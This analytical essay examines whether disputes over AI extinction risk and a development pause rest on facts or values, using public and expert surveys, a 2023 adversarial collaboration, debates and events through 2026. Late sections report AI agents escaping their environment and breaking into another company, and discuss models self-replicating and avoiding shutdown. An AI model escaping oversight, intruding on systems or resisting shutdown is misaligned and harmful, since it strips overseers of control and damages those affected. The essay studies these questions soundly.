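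Ordinary Americans who thought AI was more likely to cause extinction within fifty years were also more likely to support the pause. So were those who worried more about AI in daily life and those who expected it to do more harm than good. The link between the perceived risk of extinction and support for the pause remained after Elsey and Moss controlled for the other attitudes and for age, sex, education, income and party.

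However, belief in a substantial risk of extinction cannot account for most of the support for a pause. Only 22% of adults thought extinction within fifty years was at least moderately likely. Even if all of them supported the pause, they would make up less than half of its supporters. The others may have thought a slight chance of extinction was reason enough, or wanted a pause for some other reason, such as worry about their jobs.

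Age and gender differences also suggest that p(doom) alone did not determine people's views on a pause. Older people were less likely to think that AI would cause extinction, but the oldest group supported the pause most. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever surpass human intelligence, but more of them wanted a pause. Older people may have had less to gain from AI, or less trust in the companies that make it, but the poll did not ask about either.

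### Americans on the Statement

At the start of June, days after the Center for AI Safety published the Statement, Rethink Priorities polled another 2,407 adults. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the Statement and 26% disagreed. The results were similar when it asked whether people supported the Statement, with 58% in support and 22% opposed.

The pollsters then asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, but a minority of very high answers pulled it up. Half of adults would give 15% or less, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% would say exactly zero. They warned that people may not understand what such percentages imply, and that different wording might have produced quite different figures.

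A person could put the chance of human extinction from AI at 15% and still reject the Statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. When Elsey and Moss asked respondents in the April poll for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. Someone who puts the chance at 15% for AI and 40% for nuclear war has a high p(doom) by the standards of most AI researchers, but has good reason to want governments to deal with nuclear war first.

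### What people who rejected the Statement meant

Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new people for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* and analysed the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. It sorted their comments into themes, and a comment could count towards more than one.

The most common theme, in 36% of the comments, was that other priorities were more important. In 23.4%, people wrote that AI would not cause extinction, and in 21.6%, that it was not a threat yet. Less common themes were that people would keep AI under control (8.8%), that AI had benefits (8.8%), and that it could not cause such harm (5%).

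Some people in the largest group may have objected because of probabilities, although their objection first appears to be about values. People can give something a lower priority because they think it unlikely, and many of the comments that Rethink Priorities printed under this theme give that sort of reason. The table re-sorts eight of these comments by the reason behind the priority.

| Comment under "other priorities" | What the priority rests on |
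|---|---|
| Pandemics and resource wars are "much more realistic threats" | Likelihood |
| Environmental change will make us extinct "way way sooner" | Likelihood and timing |
| Climate change is closer, and AI that powerful is "a ways off" | Timing |
| AI can be an issue, but "we haven't gotten to that point yet" | Timing |
| "It's not nuclear war bad" | How bad the harm would be |
| AI is not "actively happening", whereas the other problems are | Timing, or a rule that present victims come first |
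| War and pandemics are a bigger issue "to the every day person" | Likelihood, or whose problems matter most |
| The government has "other higher priority tasks" | No reason given |

Four of the eight comments depend on how likely the danger is or how soon it might arrive, and a fifth on how severe it would be. The other three could reflect a difference in values, but each could also reflect a belief that AI is unlikely to kill anyone. None of the eight people wrote that extinction was likely but that something else should still come first, which would be the strongest evidence of a difference in values. Rethink Priorities chose which comments to print, so these proportions are not an estimate for everyone who cited other priorities.

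The full set of comments has a similar overlap. Of the 36% who mentioned other priorities, more than a fifth also wrote that AI was not yet a threat.

Timing is harder to classify than likelihood. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away might believe that people can safely wait, which is a prediction about how long preparation takes, or might care less about a disaster in 2080 than one in 2030, which is a value judgment. Rethink Priorities noted with some surprise that many respondents concluded "we needn't worry now" from "AI can't do this now", without saying how long preparation would take.

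Younger people's answers give the best reason to think that values played some part. In the April poll, younger people were more likely than older people to expect extinction from AI. Yet in the June poll, adults under 25 disagreed with the Statement more than any other age group, although most of them still agreed with it. In the follow-up, 43.3% of the younger people who disagreed mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older ones. Only 19.1% of the younger ones said that AI would not cause extinction, compared with 28.4% of the older ones. Younger people who disagreed therefore seem to have been less influenced than older ones by doubts about the danger, and more influenced by other concerns, particularly climate change.

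That conclusion is tentative. Half of the people who disagreed were 30 or younger, so "older" includes many people in their thirties. The researchers looked for age differences only after collecting the data and recommend checking the result with a larger sample. Young people may also think climate change is especially likely to destroy civilisation, in which case this too is partly a difference in probabilities. People's explanations may also be rationalisations. The researchers point out that someone who stopped believing their stated objection might still disagree for another reason.

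### AI researchers who gave extinction 5%

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. They surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues in October 2023 and released the results in January 2024. Grace mentions in *FAQ* a 2024 edition whose results had still not come out in October 2025.

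The survey asked participants to assume that somebody would eventually build machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, and 58% gave at least 5%.

Far fewer respondents wanted AI to slow down than the 58% who saw at least a 5% chance of disaster. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Even if everyone who preferred a slower pace was among the 58%, about two-fifths of the 58% did not want AI to slow down, although by Koppel's standard all of the 58% should have wanted to stop.

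Hinton's objection to the pause cannot explain this result, because the survey told people to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so no rival could get ahead. But researchers might still have thought that slower progress would do little for safety, or that the benefits were worth a 5% risk. The median researcher gave a 10% chance to "extremely good" outcomes and a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. About a third of all participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones but still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

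The same researchers were much keener on AI safety research, which 70% thought society should prioritise more than it did. The threshold formula would predict this, because a precaution that has smaller downsides is worth taking at a lower probability. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% can consistently want more safety research and no slowdown. It is therefore misleading to ask whether a group's p(doom) matches its policy without specifying the policy.

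Support for safety research also grew while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The share of participants who wanted to prioritise the research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. The date by which participants gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task hardly moved, from 2061 to 2060. But the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and participants came to attach more importance and difficulty to the problem of machines doing what people ask for instead of what they want. Only 167 people in 2016 and 263 in 2022 answered the question about safety research, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

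Participants' answers about particular dangers are less useful here. They rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people were concerned about a scenario because they thought it likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thought the researchers' probabilities contradicted their stated concern, since anyone who thought extinction 10% likely should feel "extreme" concern about it. But two people can both think extinction is 10% likely and differ in how much it concerns them, and a survey cannot show whose level of concern is correct.

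Only 15% of the people contacted took part. If mostly worried researchers had replied, the 5% would be too high, so Grace looked separately at participants who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines. Their median answer was also 5%. This makes it unlikely that worried researchers inflated the result, but many of the estimates therefore came from people who had hardly considered the subject. An estimate that someone first makes in a survey may have had no influence on their views about policy.

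### Voters compared with experts

That same month, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, put the same questions to AI experts and American voters. The 118 experts who finished the survey had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences, and the final sample included 396 voters. Both groups considered 18 dangers, from biased software to extinction, and estimated separately how likely each was within a decade or two and how much it would affect society.

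Voters thought the dangers were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and the gap was larger for damage. They also wanted slower development than the experts did. Despite their different beliefs about the danger, most people in both groups preferred international bodies to companies or national governments for managing AI risk.

Both groups also rated existential dangers as much less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more damaging. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this as a reason to work on every kind of danger rather than choose between present and future harms. The ratings also fit poorly with the idea that one camp sees only bias and the other only extinction.

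This compares averages, so it cannot show that the voters who feared AI most were the ones who wanted it slowed. Voters might have wanted a slower pace because they expected to lose jobs that experts expected to keep. The researchers emailed 8,000 experts and 120 agreed to take part, so those who did may have been unusual. The survey's strictest option was an indefinite pause, which someone who supported the Letter's six-month pause might have rejected.

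### Tools and agents

Field came closest to testing whether experts' factual beliefs and preferred policies are related. The 111 participants were mostly academic researchers, with some from industry and AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements and chose when humanity should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

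The answers fell into two clusters. In one, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", respondents tended to believe that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. They generally wanted advanced AI sooner. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", respondents expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and preferred to wait.

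Beliefs about switching AIs off show the pattern. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people who wanted advanced AI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. People who thought nobody should ever build it averaged 1.8. LeCun and Bengio had disagreed about almost exactly this in Toronto, so the link between that factual question and the preferred pace extended beyond a few famous scientists.

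However, the clusters mix beliefs with values. "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" is both a claim about the danger and a complaint about how other people talk. "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry. The clusters are also only loosely opposed. Seventy-seven per cent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

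Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent of participants had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. It is the general form of Bengio's argument that survival helps a machine with almost any goal. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how to supervise machines more capable than their supervisors. Among participants familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

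The causation could easily run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample was small. About one in ten of the people contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

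### Correlation and cause

The evidence fairly consistently links people's beliefs to the policies they supported. Americans who expected extinction were more likely to support a pause, and experts who thought machines could be controlled wanted them sooner. But the exceptions are too common to dismiss, and include most members of the public who supported a pause, a large share of the AI researchers who put the chance of disaster at 5% or more, and many early signatories of the Letter.

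An invented example shows why both can be true. Suppose 300 people put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another 300 put it at 1%. Each person supports a pause if their probability is above a personal threshold. In each group, 100 people have a threshold of 0.5%, 100 have a threshold of 5% and 100 have a threshold of 20%. The pause then has 200 supporters in the 10% group and 100 in the 1% group, so a pollster would find twice as much support among people who believe the risk is higher. But if everyone adopted the other group's probability, only the 200 people with the 5% threshold would change sides. Of the other 400, half would still support the pause and half would still oppose it.

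A strong correlation between people's probability estimates and the policies they support doesn't show that most of them would support different policies if their estimates changed. Someone who doesn't fit the correlation doesn't necessarily have different values either, as Hinton's case shows.

The direction of influence is also uncertain. Dislike of technology companies may make predictions of catastrophe more convincing, or a third factor, such as working in the industry, may affect both people's beliefs and what they want. Each of these surveys recorded beliefs and policy preferences at a single point in time, so none of them can separate these explanations.

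An experiment could test whether people's beliefs affect their policy views by changing the beliefs and then measuring which policies people support. Field's survey included a small one. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news story that did not mention existential risk, and then rated the nine statements again. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Because the texts hardly changed anyone's beliefs, the experiment could not show how such a change would affect policy views.

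Most of these surveys also didn't ask how much good a precaution would do, the question that separated Hinton from Bengio. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a partial exception. It reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 dangers in late 2025 under two assumptions. If everyone carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the dangers more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. If people took practical precautions, only five remained above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so these figures are not comparable with anyone's p(doom). But the two sets of answers show how much the experts expected precautions to achieve, and asking the same questions about a pause could distinguish people who thought it useless from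 those who thought its drawbacks too great.

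## Whether the sides came closer when beliefs changed

The convergence test requires people whose beliefs changed, or who at least spent enough time with their opponents to have a fair chance of changing their minds. One team of researchers arranged meetings between opponents in the spring of 2023, and events since then have tested several of the original participants in a less controlled way.

### Eight weeks with the other side

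*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from 1 April to 31 May 2023, starting ten days after the date on the Letter and ending the day after the Statement.

Eleven of the 22 participants were "sceptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the Institute's 2022 tournament. Nine of them were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting events a year or two ahead. The other eleven participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved the members of this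 second group.

The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held about 35 moderated calls, each an hour long. On each call, one sceptic and one concerned participant had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions whose answers might change those views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers counted only extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The forecasts therefore exclude a future in which billions of people live under machines that run everything, which other people include in p(doom).

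After eight weeks the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The other side's arguments contributed little to this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now looked more likely, and mentioned a public statement by leading figures, apparently the Statement. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's average fell even though its median rose.

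Such limited movement also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in these collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way.

Misunderstanding does not explain much of the deadlock either. When the organisers asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, their lists largely matched. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was the reverse, that humanity will die out only if many things go wrong.

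Whether a person assumes that extinction requires several things to go badly, or that survival requires several things to go well, can affect their estimate of the risk more than any fact about AI. Suppose there are four independent steps, each with an even chance of going well. If extinction requires all four to go badly, its probability is about 6%. If survival requires all four to go well, the probability of extinction is about 94%. Two people could agree about every step and still be that far apart, because they disagree about what happens when some steps go well and others badly.

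### What they thought would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions whose answers would be known by 2030. They tried out 33 in ten-minute forecasts and four in more depth. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

The most promising crux was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown when operating outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. Without it, the concerned group's estimate would fall to about 23%. For a typical pair who began 22.7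 percentage points apart, learning the answer would close the gap by about one point on average. Most of that would come from concerned people lowering their estimates when no such finding appeared, since both groups thought the finding unlikely.

Both groups could be wrong about what AI would achieve and still see little reason to change their minds about the danger. The sceptics put the chance of AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 at 20%, and the concerned group put it at 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. But the sceptics had said that success of this kind would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group thought it would make catastrophe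 slightly less likely.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's estimate would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics' estimate would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to put extinction at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something.

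Participants were also poor at predicting their own reactions, so a crux that someone announces in advance is only a rough guide to what would persuade them. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said the chance of catastrophe would rise to 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. After about an hour on a similar question, the group's median was 17%, lower than where it had started. Concerned participants also often expected particular new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them said they had lowered their forecasts that spring because of political attention.

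### Closer forecasts over a thousand years

The gap was much smaller when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of disasters. The disasters included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below four out of ten.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
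| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| One of the wider set of disasters before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| The same, at any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

(The rows for separate periods need not add up to the row for all of them, because each figure is a median.)

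Much of the disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong. The sceptics also expected very capable AI this century, but thought it would take a long time to master the physical world, spread through the economy and take over the last tasks that need people. On the sceptics' forecast, someone who cares equally about every century has nearly as much to fear as on the concerned group's, but someone who cares only about the years before 2100 has about a fifth as much. A slower danger also leaves more time to prepare, so even someone who cares about the distant future has good reason to worry less now.

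The two groups disagreed about extinction despite their similar totals of 30% and 40%. The concerned group gave a 12% chance to AI deliberately wiping out humanity by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The totals are close partly because the sceptics thought lesser disasters were much more likely than extinction.

### Probabilities without policies

The organisers measured probabilities and did not ask anyone what governments should do, so the project cannot show whether the two groups would have disagreed about a pause. Some of the sceptics' remarks suggest that any disagreement might have been smaller than the forecasts imply. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The median sceptic put the chance of that disaster at 1%. Another sceptic said that sceptics, too,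 regarded a 1% risk as high.

One of the quick questions bears on the Letter, because the organisers asked about enforced international agreements to halt research on AI capabilities for at least six months. The concerned group put the chance of catastrophe at 9% if governments made such agreements by 2030 and 21.75% if not. The sceptics put it at 0.09% and 0.10%. If these figures are read as estimates of a pause's effect, the concerned group expected it to cut the risk by about 59% and the sceptics by 10%.

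In the earlier invented example, a pause does as much harm as 2 million deaths. By the concerned group's figures, it would save about a billion expected lives. By the sceptics' figures, it would save 800,000, too few to justify it. But if the sceptics kept their own 0.10% estimate of the danger and accepted that a pause would remove 59% of it, the pause would save about 4.7 million expected lives and they should support it.

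That reading claims more than the data support. Participants spent only ten minutes on these forecasts, and Rosenberg and colleagues think most were describing the kind of world in which governments agree to a pause rather than the effect of the pause. In such a world, governments might be more careful, for example, or an alarming accident might have happened.

### The Munk vote and a lecture at Harvard

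Before the Munk Debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* initially reported a final vote of 61% to 39%, taken from the end of the video. The organisers later published 64% to 36%, a shift of three points, but credited the opponents with a gain of 4%. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinion. Rounding probably explains the 4% figure. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, for instance, the drop would be 3.8 points, but the organisers would report 67% and 64%.

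Neither figure is the share of people who changed their minds. If 10% of the audience had switched to opposing the motion and 7% to supporting it, 17% would have changed their minds, but the net shift would still have been three points. The voting system also broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and the people who answered may not have been typical of those who voted in the hall.

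A vote also does not show which arguments were better. One commenter thought the sceptics had the best points but moved towards Yoshua Bengio, because the sceptics had said only things the commenter already believed. Since the motion was about danger, the vote could not show whether anyone who switched had also changed their mind about a pause.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard lecture in March 2026, which asked about both the danger from AI and what priority that danger deserved. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before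 and after the event.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from wide bands, such as 40–60%. The average rose only from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 chose the same band both times. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs.

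Agreement with the Statement's sentence rose from 93% to 96%, or from 83 people before the lecture to 85 after. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. Because nearly everyone agreed at the start, the lecture could show little about whether a change in belief converts people who had rejected the priority. The audience had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title. By comparison, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in a 2024 survey. The speaker was also one of the two researchers, and people who have just listened to him may feel some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. A more useful test would use an audience whose estimates started below 5% and who thought governments should put other problems first.

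### Those who changed early, and LeCun's predictions

The clearest cases of a belief changing first came early in the dispute. Yann LeCun told The Hub that Geoffrey Hinton used to expect human-level AI in 50 or 100 years but had shortened this to perhaps 20 in the months before the debate. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed Bengio's expectations in the same way, and both men then began to warn of catastrophe. Both had spent their careers building the technology, so self-interest is not an obvious explanation. They seem to have changed their positions because they learned something new about the danger. But only Bengio signed the pause letter, and Hinton thought a pause was unworkable.

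LeCun's bet that language models like ChatGPT would disappear has eighteen months left, and so far he is losing it. If such models reach human-level intelligence, he will have to give up either his view that they would be intrinsically unsafe at that point or his confidence that AI will be safe. He could fairly answer that developers did more than make the models larger, since he had also said that the models of 2023 could not reason or plan.

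One of his reasons for confidence no longer holds. In 2023 he said it was hard to keep the best AI system running for an hour without a crash, so nobody should expect such systems to take over or copy themselves soon. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did not take over anything larger, but poor reliability no longer offers much protection.

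The evidence is mixed on his prediction that people would refuse to build AI they could not make safe. According to Axios, OpenAI paused some of its work on advanced models after the escape. But in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

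The same events should affect other 2023 critics differently. Melanie Mitchell's case rested largely on a forecast that no machine able to threaten humanity was foreseeable. Agents that can break into a company are evidence against that forecast. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender could just as well see the break-in as confirming what they had said about companies that race to deploy unsafe products. They could demand that OpenAI answer for the damage without giving extinction a higher priority than before.

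### Altman and the laboratories

Sam Altman, who had not signed the Letter, changed his position on slowing AI more visibly. In April 2026, after two attacks on his home in one week, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In late July he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), and in September he backed a slowdown (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

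New evidence is one possible reason. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own models that summer. But Altman had signed the Statement three years earlier, so he already thought extinction deserved attention. His estimate of the risk may have risen, or the same risk may have seemed more urgent once AI began to speed up its own development. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were already leaning towards a slower pace before the summer. At Davos in January, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good "so that we can get this right societally", and Amodei agreed, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

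The proposal had changed as well. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that 1,224 of them had signed by the next day. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees did not yet ask anybody to slow down.

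Under the threshold formula, preparing such tools sacrifices very little and could make a later pause much more effective. Someone could therefore reject the 2023 letter and sign the 2026 one without any change in p(doom) or values. Several signatories reasoned this way. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee called the 2026 letter the first of its kind that seemed reasonable, because it asked the government for something the laboratories could not do alone.

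Others changed their minds about what extra time would achieve. A commentator whom thezvi identifies only as Nick used to think that slowing down was pointless and that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, in 2019, would have changed nothing. By 2026 AI agents had made the best safety researchers so much faster that Nick thought six more months might decide the outcome. This new evidence is about r, the share of the danger a pause would remove, and not about how dangerous AI is.

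Soares, by contrast, thought the 2026 letter too mild. He wrote that experts disagreed about whether the chance of destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. For him, as for the sceptic who found both figures "too damn high", narrowing the range would change nothing. The comparison assumes, though, that a pause would work as closing a bridge does. That September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made Hinton's old objection, saying that America could not pause because China would not. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters", so he too placed an enormous value on what might be lost if a pause failed.

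Commercial interest could also explain some of the change. Large companies have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle complicated rules, and smaller rivals do not. A July edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports critics' fear of *regulatory capture*, in which rules meant to make AI safer end up protecting the biggest firms. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Those efforts count against OpenAI's sincerity but are not conclusive, since a company could want one national or international system and still oppose separate state laws.

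People who share a belief about AI risk can still act differently, as two employees at Anthropic did. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly said Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, but he also said the company was trying its best. They may have disagreed about whether someone can do more good inside the company, or about whether it is wrong to take part at all.

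### How a dispute about values can look factual

Rosenberg and colleagues were struck that thoughtful people could argue for so long and converge so little. They leave open how much of anyone's belief came from explicit arguments, how much from a general outlook that is hard to put into words, and how much from motives unrelated to evidence. They refer to research on *motivated reasoning*, in which people judge evidence partly by whether they like the conclusion it supports. Such people check unwelcome claims more carefully than welcome ones and sincerely believe the result.

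Small biases of this kind compound in a long argument. If a neutral person gave each of the three premises of the case for catastrophe an even chance, their combined probability would be 12.5%. An investor who is keen on AI might lower each to 40%, and a campaigner who distrusts the companies might raise each to 60%. The investor would then arrive at 6.4% and the campaigner at 21.6%. No single judgement is outrageous, but one result is more than three times the other, and a threshold of 10% lies between them. The two will then argue about the premises, although their difference began with what each of them wanted.

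People also find it easier to argue about facts in public. Few will say that they would accept some risk to everyone else for the sake of their company, or that they care little about what happens after they die. "There is no evidence for extinction" and "we cannot rule it out" sound better. As in Stevenson's wage dispute, settling the factual question will not end an argument that is really about attitudes.

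One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that the concerned group had more at stake. If its members are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2 or 3%. The reader did not claim that superforecasters were unbiased, and those who made their names by resisting dramatic stories may be slow to accept one. Among other sceptics, engineers may want to go on building, and people who study discriminatory software may lose funding if governments turn their attention to superintelligence.

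Karl von Wendt sided with Tegmark and Bengio in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. He was not sure whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came with his job at Meta. He also called himself heavily biased and wrote that he would have been among the 8% of the audience who were unwilling to change their minds.

Group loyalty can work in the same way without anyone noticing. Most people cannot check the technical arguments themselves, so they rely on people they trust, who tend to share their outlook. Eleven people who agree may then be repeating one person's judgement. Among the first 1,095 signatures on the 2026 letter, staff at Anthropic had signed at about five times the rate of staff at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, 9.8% against 1.9% by one rough count. The count is consistent with three explanations: Anthropic's employees may know more about the danger, the company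 may attract people who already fear it, or signing may be easier when the chief executive has signed.

The concerned group relied more on long theoretical arguments, and the sceptics on how slowly the world usually changes. This difference need not reflect bias. A second reader of the summary suggested that it followed from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the past. Neither approach has a better record so far. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term questions from its 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, and both had underestimated AI progress.

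Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project will have answers by the end of 2030. The participants wrote down in advance how much each answer should move them, so the organisers could go back and compare. Someone who shifts roughly as predicted is probably following the evidence. If a crux resolves against someone and they then decide it never mattered, they may have misjudged the question in ten minutes, as several participants did in 2023. But if the same person does this repeatedly, and always in the direction of a policy they already favoured, motive becomes the better explanation.
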